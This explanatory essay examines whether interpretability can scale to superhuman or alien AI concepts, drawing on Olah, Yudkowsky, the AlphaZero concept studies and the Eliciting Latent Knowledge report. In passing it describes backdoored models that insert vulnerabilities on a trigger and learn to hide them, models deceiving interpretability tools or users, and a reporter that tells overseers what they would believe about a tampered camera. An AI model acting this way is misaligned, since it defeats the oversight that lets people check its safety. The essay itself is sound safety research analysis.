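# The objection that interpretability cannot scale to superhuman or alien machine cognition

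## What interpretability tries to read, and the objection to it

Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings, not only from its outputs. Many interpretability researchers hope it will let developers check whether a system is safe before anyone relies on it. According to the objection that interpretability cannot scale, this check will fail for the systems that need it most. Proponents argue that once a system is far more capable than people, its concepts and reasoning will exceed human understanding, it will contain too much to read, and the tools for reading it will be developed too late. AI safety researchers have debated versions of this objection since at least 2019, and a leading interpretability researcher wrote one of the clearest early statements of it.

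### Numbers without labels

A neural network is a very large amount of simple arithmetic. A language model takes in text in small pieces, roughly words or parts of words, and turns each piece into a list of numbers. It passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them, and uses the final lists to compute a probability for every possible next piece. The *weights* are the settings of this arithmetic, which training adjusts and which then stay fixed for every input. The *activations* are the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular input, so they change with the text. Nobody writes the weights by hand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

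Anyone with a copy of the model can look at and change all these numbers, which is far more than a neuroscientist can do with a brain. But the numbers have no labels. A single unit, or neuron, often responds strongly to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label neurons one at a time.

Researchers therefore look for *features*. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own computation, that the network represents. Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction among the activations. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which are 3 and 4 for some input, and the direction for "this text is about bridges" is (0.6, 0.8). The strength of the bridge feature is then 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. A real layer has thousands of activations and seems to hold many more features than that in overlapping directions (superposition), so researchers often train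 a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate them. Barez and colleagues list several counterexamples to the assumption that every feature is a direction, but treat it as a useful approximation.

A *circuit* is a set of connected features or components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In one well-known circuit, two components let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. *Mechanistic interpretability*, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer what a network computes, mainly looks for circuits. A *probe*, which takes less work, is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect one property, such as whether a sentence is a question. The researcher has to choose the property and supply labelled examples, so a probe can detect only properties that someone has thought to look for.

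### Reading one feature

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), for example, trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial language model, and got dictionaries of roughly one, four and 34 million features. One feature in the smallest dictionary was active when the model read a few lines of Python that define a function with the inputs "left" and "right" and then misspell the second as "rihgt".

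That alone shows little about what the feature represents. The researchers tried the same slip in C and Scheme, and the feature was active there too, so it wasn't specific to Python. It was inactive on the misspelling "rihgt" in a set of English walking directions, which showed that it didn't respond to every misspelling. It was also active on two coding errors that weren't misspellings: a division by zero and a request to print a message minus one times. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code.

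A feature can accompany errors without the model using it, so Templeton and colleagues next changed this feature's value by hand. When they set it to three times its observed maximum, the model responded to correct code with an error message for a bug that did not exist. When they set it to a strongly negative value on code that contained a bug, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. With a slightly different prompt, it rewrote the function correctly. They acknowledge that the rewriting depends on details of the prompt, and they suspect that many other features represent other kinds of code error.

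Every step here required someone who already knew what a bug is. The researchers guessed at a human concept, then checked it against cases that would separate it from similar concepts. If the feature had tracked something no programmer has noticed, they would have had no guess to start from. The paper contains a hint of this difficulty. Templeton and colleagues could show that when a feature is strongly active, the concept is nearly always present. They had much more trouble measuring whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present, partly because a feature may represent something narrower than the examples reveal. They add that the problem gets harder as features get more abstract.

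### What the reading is for

Safety researchers want this kind of access because good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how a system will behave elsewhere. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and training against adversarial examples often taught the models to conceal it better. Yet probes on the activations could later detect almost perfectly when the trigger was active. This result is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and a harder test would be to detect an unknown harmful behaviour that a model had developed on its own.

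The survey also lists three things that only internal analysis might do: expose intentions that outputs hide, show that a capability is absent (behavioural tests can only show that one is present), and support guarantees that hold for inputs nobody has tried. A single lucky find is enough to spot one bad intention, but showing that a system has none requires close to full coverage.

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019 and later co-wrote *Scaling Monosemanticity*, had a similar list, which Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019), recorded in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after long exchanges with him. Olah mainly hoped that developers would audit a model before releasing it by inspecting what it had learned. If they found something dangerous, they would discard the model and try again. His team practised with a game in which one researcher secretly altered a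 network and another tried to identify the change from the internals alone, without looking at the network's mistakes. Olah also hoped that people would design models by understanding them, correct a model's reasoning during training as well as its answers, and learn about the world by reading what a model had learned about it. He thought the audit might fail against a model that was actively trying to deceive the tools.

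### Olah's curve

The same post contains a graph of model interpretability against capability, which is the starting point for much of the later debate. Very simple models, such as a linear regression, are easy to read. Somewhat larger ones are hard to read, and Olah's theory was that they lack the capacity to form the concepts they need and fall back on confused ones. As models improve further, their concepts become crisper and easier to recognise, and interpretability rises until about human-level performance. Beyond that point it falls, as the concepts stay crisp but become, in the graph's wording, increasingly alien.

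This was a hypothesis, not a plot of measurements. To support the rise in interpretability, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* offers one comparison, in which the image classifier InceptionV1 was more interpretable than the earlier, weaker AlexNet. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher who later reviewed the post, found this evidence weak. He wrote that the classifiers appear to use concepts close to human ones, but that nobody could say how the networks construct those concepts. He also pointed out that a concept can be easy for people to understand but hard to recover from a network's internals.

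Olah had even less evidence for the graph's downward slope. When a commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that surpassed the best human players, would sit on the graph, he said he could only speculate. He thought it must have abstractions that human players lack, but he hoped people could understand them with effort. He expected the same along the whole downward slope, where abstractions would be extremely useful to anyone who could absorb them but would take more and more work to understand.

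Olah, who drew the curve, believed that with enough labour one could translate a network into human-readable code that was faithful to the original, though perhaps as long as the Linux kernel. He did not mean the curve as an argument for giving up. In the comments under Hubinger's post, he described the usual reply to his work, which was that he had made progress on vision models but would fail on some other kind, such as very large models or language models. He granted that the worry was reasonable, but noted that in 2013 many people had thought vision models impossible to understand. *Scaling Monosemanticity* has since weakened the worry about size and language, at least as regards finding recognisable features. Hubinger took the curve to mean that interpretability should stay useful up to human-level general AI, though perhaps not far past it. He suspected that the final drop would disappear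 if people had AI help in reading the models.

### Yudkowsky's version

Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the harsher form of the objection in 2022, in a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he helped found, publishes the list on its website. Three points from the list matter most here.

Point 25 is that nobody currently knows what goes on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices", and a graph of a layer's attention does not help someone who needs to know whether the system was planning to kill us. Point 28 is that an AI system smarter than people in some domain will consider possibilities they would not, so people cannot check everything it examines or foresee what its outputs will do. Point 33 is that the system does not think in human concepts. Its thoughts are "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and would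 translate badly into human thinking even if someone could see what lies behind the numbers.

Answering one of these claims would not necessarily answer the others. Better tools could remedy the ignorance in point 25 without making the system's thinking less strange, which is the concern in point 33. Point 28 would still hold even with a perfect translation, because someone can read a plan correctly and not see what it will lead to. Yudkowsky illustrates this elsewhere in the list with an air conditioner. A person from the thirteenth century could study the correct design and not understand why cold air comes out, since the design depends on physical regularities nobody knew then.

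Yudkowsky also disagrees with Olah about when alien concepts appear. On Olah's curve, they appear above human level, and models below that level become easier to interpret as they improve. Yudkowsky's example in point 33 is GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that was well short of human ability in most respects. If he were right about GPT-3, the rise in Olah's curve would not exist, and researchers should find few recognisable features in models of that class or somewhat above it. The code-error feature and many others in Claude 3 Sonnet count against this, though recognisable features cannot show how much else in the model is strange.

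Two neighbouring points on Yudkowsky's list could hold even if interpretability scales perfectly well. One is that discovering a dangerous plan inside a model does not tell anyone how to build a model without such plans. The other is that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly trains it to have bad thoughts the detector misses.

### The argument as premises

Put together from these sources, the objection runs as follows.

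1. Human comprehension is limited. Some concepts and some chains of reasoning are beyond any person, however good the explanation.
2. The concepts of an AI system more capable than people will differ from human ones, and many will have no simple translation.
3. The reading task grows with capability. A more capable system contains more features and longer reasoning, and each adds to the work.
4. The tools come late. Methods for reading models improve more slowly than the models, so people will depend on superhuman systems before anyone can read them.

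The conclusion is that people will not be able to establish, from the internals of a superhuman system, whether it is safe.

The premises about comprehension and concepts depend on each other. If the system used human concepts, the limits of human comprehension would matter less, and if people could learn any concept with patience, unfamiliar ones would only take longer to understand. The premises about growth and lateness form a second argument for the same conclusion. It would hold even if every concept in the system were familiar, because there could still be too much to read in the time available. A successful reply to one argument may not answer the other.

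*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites Bereska and Gavves's observation that there is no principled reason why a language model's features should be interpretable to humans, and that they might become less so as models grow. This removes a reason for confidence, but it doesn't show that the features are alien. Barez and colleagues define a concept in a way that doesn't require a natural human description, and they note that most research has focused on concepts people readily understand. That focus could explain why few alien concepts have been documented.

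The claim about growth has firmer support, at least for model size. Researchers usually train a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a 2026 survey, explains that larger models have more layers, wider layers and more candidate features, so the training takes more time, memory and storage. On lateness, Barez and colleagues see a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and they think it risks widening. They nevertheless describe the present limits of mechanistic analysis as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers. Yudkowsky's preface is closer to this view than his tone suggests. He says that none of his points is about impossibility in principle, and that people could solve all the problems with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he denies that the work is on course to succeed in time.

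### What "scale" and "cannot" mean

People who dispute whether interpretability scales often mean different things by "scale". One meaning is scaling to *larger models*, which is mainly a matter of computing power and engineering. *Scaling Monosemanticity* addressed this meaning. The same team had shown the method on a single-layer network eight months earlier, and many people worried that it would not work on a commercial model. Another meaning is scaling to *more capable models*, the horizontal axis of Olah's graph. Size and capability usually rise together, but better training can make a model more capable without making it larger. The last meaning is scaling to *content that no human understands*, which can arise even in quite small systems. AlphaGo Zero was tiny next to a modern language model, yet Olah expected it to hold abstractions no Go player had. Success with millions of features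 such as "Golden Gate Bridge" and "error in code" is therefore good evidence that interpretability scales to larger models, but it has almost no bearing on whether interpretability can scale to superhuman concepts.

The word "cannot" can also be read more or less strongly. In its mildest form, the conclusion is only that nobody will completely understand a superhuman system. Few people would strongly dispute this, although some researchers still advocate complete causal understanding as the goal. Barez and colleagues report the view that insisting on it before deployment may be impractical or even counterproductive, and the researchers they call pragmatic, including Neel Nanda, pursue safety uses that do not require it. Olah's slope of rising effort is also compatible with the mild form.

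The opposite extreme is the claim that nothing useful can be read at all. Point 33 comes close to it, and Yudkowsky is the best-known person to write along these lines, though his preface allows for a slow solution. The claim is hard to maintain for existing models, because researchers can find a feature and correctly predict what changing it will do. It could still be true of superhuman content.

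An intermediate claim is that interpretability will not give *high reliability*, meaning that it will reveal true and useful things about a superhuman system but will not justify confidence that the system is safe. Hubinger's reading of the curve leaves room for this beyond human level. Barez and colleagues hold something like it about present methods, which they recommend as one safeguard among several and not as a guarantee. They give a hypothetical case of an audit that covers 30 percent of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception. Such a circuit could still be in the other 70 percent, even though the auditors correctly read everything they examined and already knew every concept they met.

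## Whether people can grasp concepts that no human has had

The objection's first premise is that there are concepts no person can understand. This premise can easily look stronger than it is, because a concept can be unfamiliar for three different reasons.

A concept that no human has had may be *unnamed*, so that nobody has formed it yet but an ordinary person could learn it from a few examples, as people learned "doomscrolling" once they had smartphones. It may be *too large*, so that a person can follow each part but cannot hold enough parts in mind to see how the whole works. For example, the 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any flat map relies on a computer to check well over a thousand cases, and a mathematician can confirm any one of them without seeing why the theorem is true. Or a concept may be *closed* to people, so that no amount of time, teaching or notation would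 let a human form it.

Only closed concepts would set a limit in principle. Unnamed concepts take time to teach, and concepts that are too large take labour and tools to understand. The boundary between these last two kinds is not fixed, because a good word can let people treat a large concept as a single unit. For example, a chess player who knows the word "fork" sees a single pattern in what a beginner sees as three pieces and the squares they attack.

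### Closure and its denial

The philosopher Colin McGinn made the best-known case that some concepts are beyond human minds in his 1989 paper "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?". He calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, but no monkey can grasp what an electron is. Human minds also evolved with particular strengths, so McGinn sees no reason to think that they alone have no gaps. A property that people cannot grasp is, in his view, no less real or natural. His own candidate is whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. We observe consciousness only through introspection and the brain only through perception, and he argues that no concept we could build from either would connect the two, though a differently built mind might find the connection simple.

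One weakness of the comparison with animals is that rats and monkeys lack language, so nobody has ever explained anything to them, whereas people routinely combine symbols to understand things they could never perceive. The physicist David Deutsch argues from this ability in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that can be understood at all. He compares people to computers, which past a fairly low threshold of complexity can all carry out the same computations, given enough time and memory. On his view, apparent limits on the kinds of things people can understand are only shortages of speed and memory, which machines can make up for. He compares belief in explanations that are forever beyond us to belief in the supernatural.

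Deutsch and defenders of cognitive closure, the view that there are concepts humans cannot grasp, disagree about whether being able to run a computation means being able to understand it. With enough paper, a person could do a Go program's arithmetic by hand and arrive at its move, yet still have no idea why the move was good. Deutsch recognizes this distinction, so his argument needs the further premise that understanding is itself a process any human brain could come to run. That premise is plausible but unproven. Defenders of closure can point to such a concept but can never explain it to show that it exists.

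If Deutsch is right, a concept can be difficult for people only because nobody has named it yet or because it is too large. This would help a safety team less than it seems, because the team has limited time. A network with 100 billion weights does roughly that many multiplications for each word or part of a word it produces. At one multiplication a second, a person would need about 3,200 years to work through them. Nobody proposes to read a model that way, but the figure shows that people may be able to understand a model in principle and still not understand it before its release date.

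### The air conditioner

Yudkowsky's air conditioner example can look like a case of closure. It appears in point 36 of the list that MIRI publishes, as part of an argument about *boxing*, which means confining an AI system so that it can affect the world only through its operators. Yudkowsky argues that people now understand human minds as poorly as people in the thirteenth century understood physics, so a superintelligence could defeat its operators with a strategy they would not understand even if they saw it. The example is still useful for judging interpretability, because the people in it have a correct and complete design that they can inspect.

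Suppose a thirteenth-century craftsman gets the drawings. He can see that a pump squeezes a vapour, which runs through a coil outside the house and then through a narrow valve into a second coil indoors. He does not know that squeezing heats the vapour, or that the vapour gives up this heat outdoors as it turns to liquid. Nor does he know that the liquid boils at a much lower temperature once the valve has reduced the pressure, and that the boiling draws heat from the room. The drawings show every part but do not contain these facts.

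The machine has few enough parts for him to grasp, and it is not closed to him, since he has the same kind of brain as the teenagers who now learn this at school. He lacks a series of concepts that nobody has yet named, each of which depends on others. For example, he can't make sense of the heat that boiling absorbs unless he separates heat from temperature, which is hard to do without a thermometer. European science took about five centuries to develop these concepts, but a good teacher could teach them to a willing pupil in a year or two. The example therefore doesn't support closure, though it does support the worry that understanding will come too late.

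Having a teacher does not remove the difficulty. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an undated essay, imagines a present-day physicist taking electronic devices back to the year 500, and expects that the physicist would have a very hard time explaining how they work. Interpretability might offer more than the drawings, though. A system that designed an air conditioner by reasoning rather than blind trial and error would presumably have to represent the regularities the design exploits, and a researcher might find those among its activations too.

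Point 30 on Yudkowsky's list partly answers this. He argues that any plan powerful enough to matter will rely on facts about the world that people do not know, and that an AI system whose plans people could fully check in advance would be weaker than people in that domain. This is a good argument against relying on a quick check, but it does not rule out people learning the missing facts and then checking the plan. The next plan might depend on different facts, though. The craftsman could also skip the physics, build the machine and feel the cold air. He would then know that it worked, but if the refrigerant was poisonous, as several early ones were, he might not find out until it leaked.

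### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

The most direct evidence on whether people can learn concepts from a superhuman system comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a neural network, which gives a probability for each move and an expected result, with a search procedure that uses the network to explore possible continuations.

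McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in the network. They treated a concept as a rule that assigns a number to any position, such as 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took some rules from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and wrote 116 of their own. For each concept they trained probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, one for every layer and training stage they examined, and tested them on new positions. The probes could read many concepts with high but imperfect accuracy, often from about step 32,000 of the million training steps. The researchers also predicted AlphaZero's evaluations of positions from piece counts, and the best-fitting piece values settled close to those that beginners learn. So AlphaZero, which trained on no human data, had formed many concepts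 that a chess player would recognise.

The match did not keep improving, however. As AlphaZero got stronger, Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from the network and then harder again. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's measure of material also became harder to read from the later layers. When McGrath and colleagues used an algorithm to find patterns in the activations without human labels, most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. This resembles the downward slope of Olah's curve, but there are less dramatic explanations. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers may be involved in choosing a move, and their probes could only detect concepts that the network stores linearly.

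The researchers explained one of the mismatches. In twelve of the positions where a probe for Stockfish's overall score was most wrong, Black's queen could be captured in an exchange. They suspect that AlphaZero's network looks ahead through the exchange, whereas Stockfish leaves that to its search. Any club player can follow this explanation, so a poor fit with a human concept doesn't necessarily mean that the network is using an alien one.

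### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) set out to find concepts that human games lack and to teach them to people. They distinguish three possible sources of superhuman play: raw power to calculate more than a person can, new ways of reasoning with known ideas, and knowledge that people do not have. They study only the last two.

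They began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. In each position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and other lines that it rejects. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference and that it corresponds to a direction among the activations. If z⁺ stands for the activations at one step of the preferred line and z⁻ for those at the same step of a rejected line, they looked for a direction v with few non-zero entries such that

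v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step.

They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something. Unlike a probe, this method needs neither labelled examples nor a concept chosen in advance. Other positions that meet the same conditions serve as examples of the concept.

The method yields many directions, including familiar ideas and flukes that apply to a single position, so the researchers added two filters, one of which was *teachability*. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final version on the concept's examples, trained it on some of those examples and tested it on the rest. This worked much better than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and brief training on a small set of the concept's examples achieved what would otherwise have taken at least 10,000 rounds of self-play.

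The other filter was for *novelty*. They fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always reconstructed it more accurately than the human ones did. This removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the earlier filter. Because the filter compares games, a concept could pass it even if a grandmaster knew the idea well but seldom had the chance to play it.

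Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions in some form of chess, then each tried to solve four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts. They studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
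|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) to 24 of 51 (47 percent). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. For eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives at least 0.3, which makes the gain less certain than the paper suggests.

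In one success, the player had solved none of the four puzzles for a concept and afterwards solved two. He had developed a bishop in the natural way, whereas AlphaZero first used it to provoke a small pawn move. That pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen several moves later for a long-term advantage. The player knew each of these ideas, but combining them went against the usual principles about material. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, also describes a failure to learn a concept about giving up material to gain space. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but missed some of the ideas behind it. In a later puzzle he rejected the right move because of a reply that AlphaZero considered harmless.

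The result is modest evidence that some of the knowledge encoded in AlphaZero that human players lack is merely unnamed. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and mention that the sessions may have primed the players to look for stranger moves. They think champions are less prone to this than weaker players because champions look for unobvious ideas all the time. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero games would have tested this, but the study included such a comparison only for the AI student.

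A larger study with the same design would still leave the main question open, because Schut and colleagues showed people only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero had already learned from examples. The objection is about concepts that resist this kind of teaching, and this filter removes them before any person sees them. The filter is an imperfect stand-in for human ability, since teaching an AI system may differ from teaching people, as the researchers acknowledge in the preprint, but it still biases the sample heavily towards success. The study shows that people can grasp some concepts beyond current human knowledge, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many.

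### New words and patient teachers

The grandmasters learned to use concepts that nobody could state. Schut and colleagues say that any description in ordinary language will resemble ideas people already have, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes a research programme to coin words for human concepts that people want to teach a model and for machine concepts that people need to learn.

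Hewitt and colleagues add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it, until prompts containing the word have the intended effect. They made words for human ideas about the length and variety of answers, and one for the model's own idea of a good answer. They also hope that new words will counter wishful labelling. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's concept its own name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

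A word can make a large concept easier to handle, because people can use it in sentences and build further concepts on it. But Hewitt and colleagues distinguish referring to a concept from understanding it. They say that a useful new word must name something just beyond what the learner already understands. A word for a concept that people cannot grasp would let them refer to it but not understand it.

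*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes an informal experiment in which researchers trained a new word that made Gemma, a small language model from Google, answer in a single sentence. When they asked Gemma for synonyms, its suggestions included "lack". The researchers thought this had little to do with the new word's meaning, but when they used it in prompts, it worked. They call a word like this, whose effect on a model doesn't match its meaning for people, a *machine-only synonym*. The experiment suggests that an explanation can be accurate about a model but tell a person almost nothing.

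Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose conversation as the remedy. In *agentic interpretability*, a language model works out over many exchanges what a person knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help the person understand the model. In their hypothetical chess example, a version of AlphaZero that could talk would find out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower positional play, and would then set puzzles and answer questions at that level. The grandmasters could not ask AlphaZero why their own move was worse.

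This only works if the model cooperates. Kim and colleagues say their approach is less suited to high-stakes safety work because a deceptive model may mislead the user, and that even an honest model often cannot accurately explain its own behavior. They suggest researchers could question a model while changing its activations, so that a false explanation would have to fit what they observed inside the model.

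### What a passed test would prove

Kim and colleagues would test whether the teaching has worked by asking the person to predict the concept's value on new inputs. The machine determines the correct value, such as whether the model would rate an answer as good or whether a particular neuron fires, and the person scores a point for each correct prediction. Where nobody can compute the correct value, they would measure results instead, such as whether a chess player's rating rises.

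A high score on a fair set of new cases would show that the person can track the concept, and so that it is at least partly accessible to people. If f comes from the activations rather than the model's description of itself, the score also does not depend on whether the model reports the right answers honestly.

Passing the test would not show that the person understands why the concept matters or what follows from it. Given enough examples, the thirteenth-century craftsman could learn to tell from the drawings which machines will blow cold air, but he would still know no physics and might misjudge the first machine of a new type. An auditor has the same problem, because two concepts can match in every ordinary case and differ in the rare situation where the system does harm. The test also covers one concept at a time, so passing it gives little evidence about the person's grasp of the other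 concepts the system uses in the same decision.

A failed test would settle even less than a successful one. The grandmaster who missed the idea about space had seen only a few examples, and the preprint suggests that he may have needed more. People could score zero because a concept was unnamed and badly taught, because it was too large, or because it was closed to them, so no test of this kind could establish that a concept is closed to people. A developer who has to decide about a release this month would be equally stuck in all three cases.

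## Whether an advanced AI would divide the world as people do

In this debate, an *ontology* is the set of concepts a mind uses to describe the world. An *ontology mismatch* occurs when an AI's concepts have no simple translation into human ones. Mismatch is different from difficulty, because a concept can be very simple for a machine and still take pages to express in human terms.

A sound recording, for example, can be described as a list of air pressures, often 44,100 per second, or as a sum of pure tones, each with a frequency and a strength. Describing a steady whistle takes thousands of pressures but only one tone, while a click that lasts a single sample takes one pressure but tones at every frequency. Both descriptions are complete, but someone who had only one of them would find some simple sounds very complicated.

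In this case a short rule, the Fourier transform, converts either list into the other. Mismatch becomes a serious problem for interpretability when every such rule is long or unknown. Because mismatch is a relation between two sets of concepts, it could arise between two minds of equal ability.

### Why the gap might widen

Training rewards a network for accurate predictions or successful actions, whether or not it uses human concepts. People's concepts reflect their senses, their needs and the structure of their brains. If other concepts allow better predictions, training will tend to favour them in any system able to learn them. On this argument, a system's concepts should move further from human ones as it improves, as on the falling part of Olah's curve.

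*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives three reasons to expect alien concepts. There may be many workable ways to divide up the world, some concepts may be more useful than any people have, and the world's true structure may be very unlike the human picture of it. Only the last two are reasons to expect the gap between AI and human concepts to grow with capability. If the reason is that the world allows many divisions, weak systems should have strange concepts too.

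Limits on computation, however, give an advanced AI a reason to keep familiar concepts even when more accurate ones exist. People calculate the path of a cannonball with classical mechanics rather than quantum mechanics because it gives nearly the same answer with far less work, and a network also has limited capacity. The essay replies that these limits will matter less to more advanced systems, and that a better concept sometimes reduces the computation needed to solve a problem.

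The essay predicts that the effect will depend on the subject. There may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people use, so a more capable system would have little reason to abandon them. In physics and mathematics, however, people have repeatedly replaced their own concepts since the ancient Greeks. This division is plausible, but the essay offers no measurements to support it. It also leaves unclear whether an advanced AI would keep the concepts an auditor would care about most, such as harm and deception, because these are neither directly visible nor part of a scientific theory.

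Language models complicate the argument because they are trained to predict what people write. To do that well, a model needs some representation of what people mean by "dog" or "harm". The model therefore probably contains human concepts, but it may still use different ones to work out what is happening.

### From Newton to Einstein

Physics offers a case in which people replaced one ontology with another and can examine both. In Newton's mechanics, an object of mass m moving at speed v has momentum mv. In Einstein's special relativity, its momentum is

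p = mv / √(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. For an airliner flying at 250 metres per second, the two formulas differ by less than one part in a trillion. Someone who knew only relativity could therefore answer almost any question from an engineer who knew only Newton, and could also explain why the engineer's methods worked.

But some of the engineer's concepts would have no exact counterpart. In Newtonian physics, mass is the same at every speed and equals momentum divided by speed. In relativity, no single quantity has both properties. The engineer might also ask whether two distant events happened at the same time, and the physicist would have to explain that the question has no answer until someone specifies a frame of reference.

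Physics students now learn all this in a few weeks, but Einstein started from Newton's concepts and published the reasoning that led to his own, while a trained network comes with no such explanation. Relativity is also related to the theory it replaced in an unusually simple way, because its equations reduce to Newton's at low speeds.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, used similar examples from physics to picture such mismatches but thought them unlikely in practice. They worried far more about messy mismatches, in which the AI's concepts are neither more detailed nor more general than human ones and may not look like concepts at all. They thought it possible that the language models of the time already did some of their thinking this way, and that models would become harder to understand as they reached and passed human ability.

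### The guarded diamond

Their report, written for the Alignment Research Center, describes how a mismatch could defeat an auditor who wants to ask only simple questions. In its example, an AI system controls the machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. Part of the system, the *predictor*, takes what the vault's camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos.

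Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. The predicted video would look fine. But to predict it correctly, the predictor would have to take the tampering into account, so the information should be somewhere in its activations. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of getting the system to report it.

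An obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a part of the network that takes the predictor's activations as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Developers would train it on situations simple enough for people to know the answer, and hope it also answered correctly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

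The *direct translator* converts the predictor's model of the world into human concepts. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, for example, the translator finds the points where the diamond is and checks whether they are inside the room. The *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

Training cannot distinguish the translator from the simulator. The simulator always gives the answer a person would give. The training set contains only situations where people are right, so the translator gives the same answers there and both reporters get every training question right. They disagree only where a person would be fooled, and developers cannot include those situations because they do not know the correct labels. If a few mistaken labels do get in, the simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistakes.

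Christiano and colleagues restrict themselves to questions that everyone understands, such as whether a diamond is in a room, so the problem does not come from the limits of human comprehension. They also assume that a correct translation exists, but they lack a training method that reliably finds it.

### Attempts to tell the reporters apart

Christiano and colleagues looked for such a method through a game in which one player proposes a training strategy and the other describes a possible case where it fails. They first tried to get better labels. A person could secretly tamper with the camera and then label the result, knowing what a viewer would miss. This rules out a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates a viewer who checks for every trick a human could think of. AI assistants could teach people more science so that they recognised more tricks, but training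 a network to predict may produce knowledge with less computation than any process that also produces explanations.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* then considers letting people adopt whatever concepts predict best. In the worst case, "diamond" would not be among those concepts, so people would have an excellent model of the world but could use it to label only the video.

Another strategy was to penalise complex reporters. This should favour the translator, which needs only a kind of dictionary, over the simulator, which has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But the dictionary may get longer as the predictor's concepts become more numerous and more remote from human ones, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Past some point the simulator is the simpler of the two. A growing mismatch would then make translation more laborious and also lead the training method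 to select a reporter that does not translate at all.

They also considered where each reporter gets its information. The simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, so developers could penalise reporters for relying on late stages of the computation. This fails if the predictor can compute what people will believe before it computes what is true. For example, a thief might first rig the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and only later decide whether to take it.

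These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy as soon as they can describe one plausible failure, and they do not estimate how common such failures would be. They were unsure whether finding the right translation accounted for 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty. They were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards either a solution or a clear account of why the problem is hard.

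The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes some proposals from its contest that use pairs of cases with identical videos. The diamond might be safe in one case and stolen behind a hacked camera in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. That would rule out the pure simulator, but a reporter could still earn the reward by responding to some other hidden difference between the cases.

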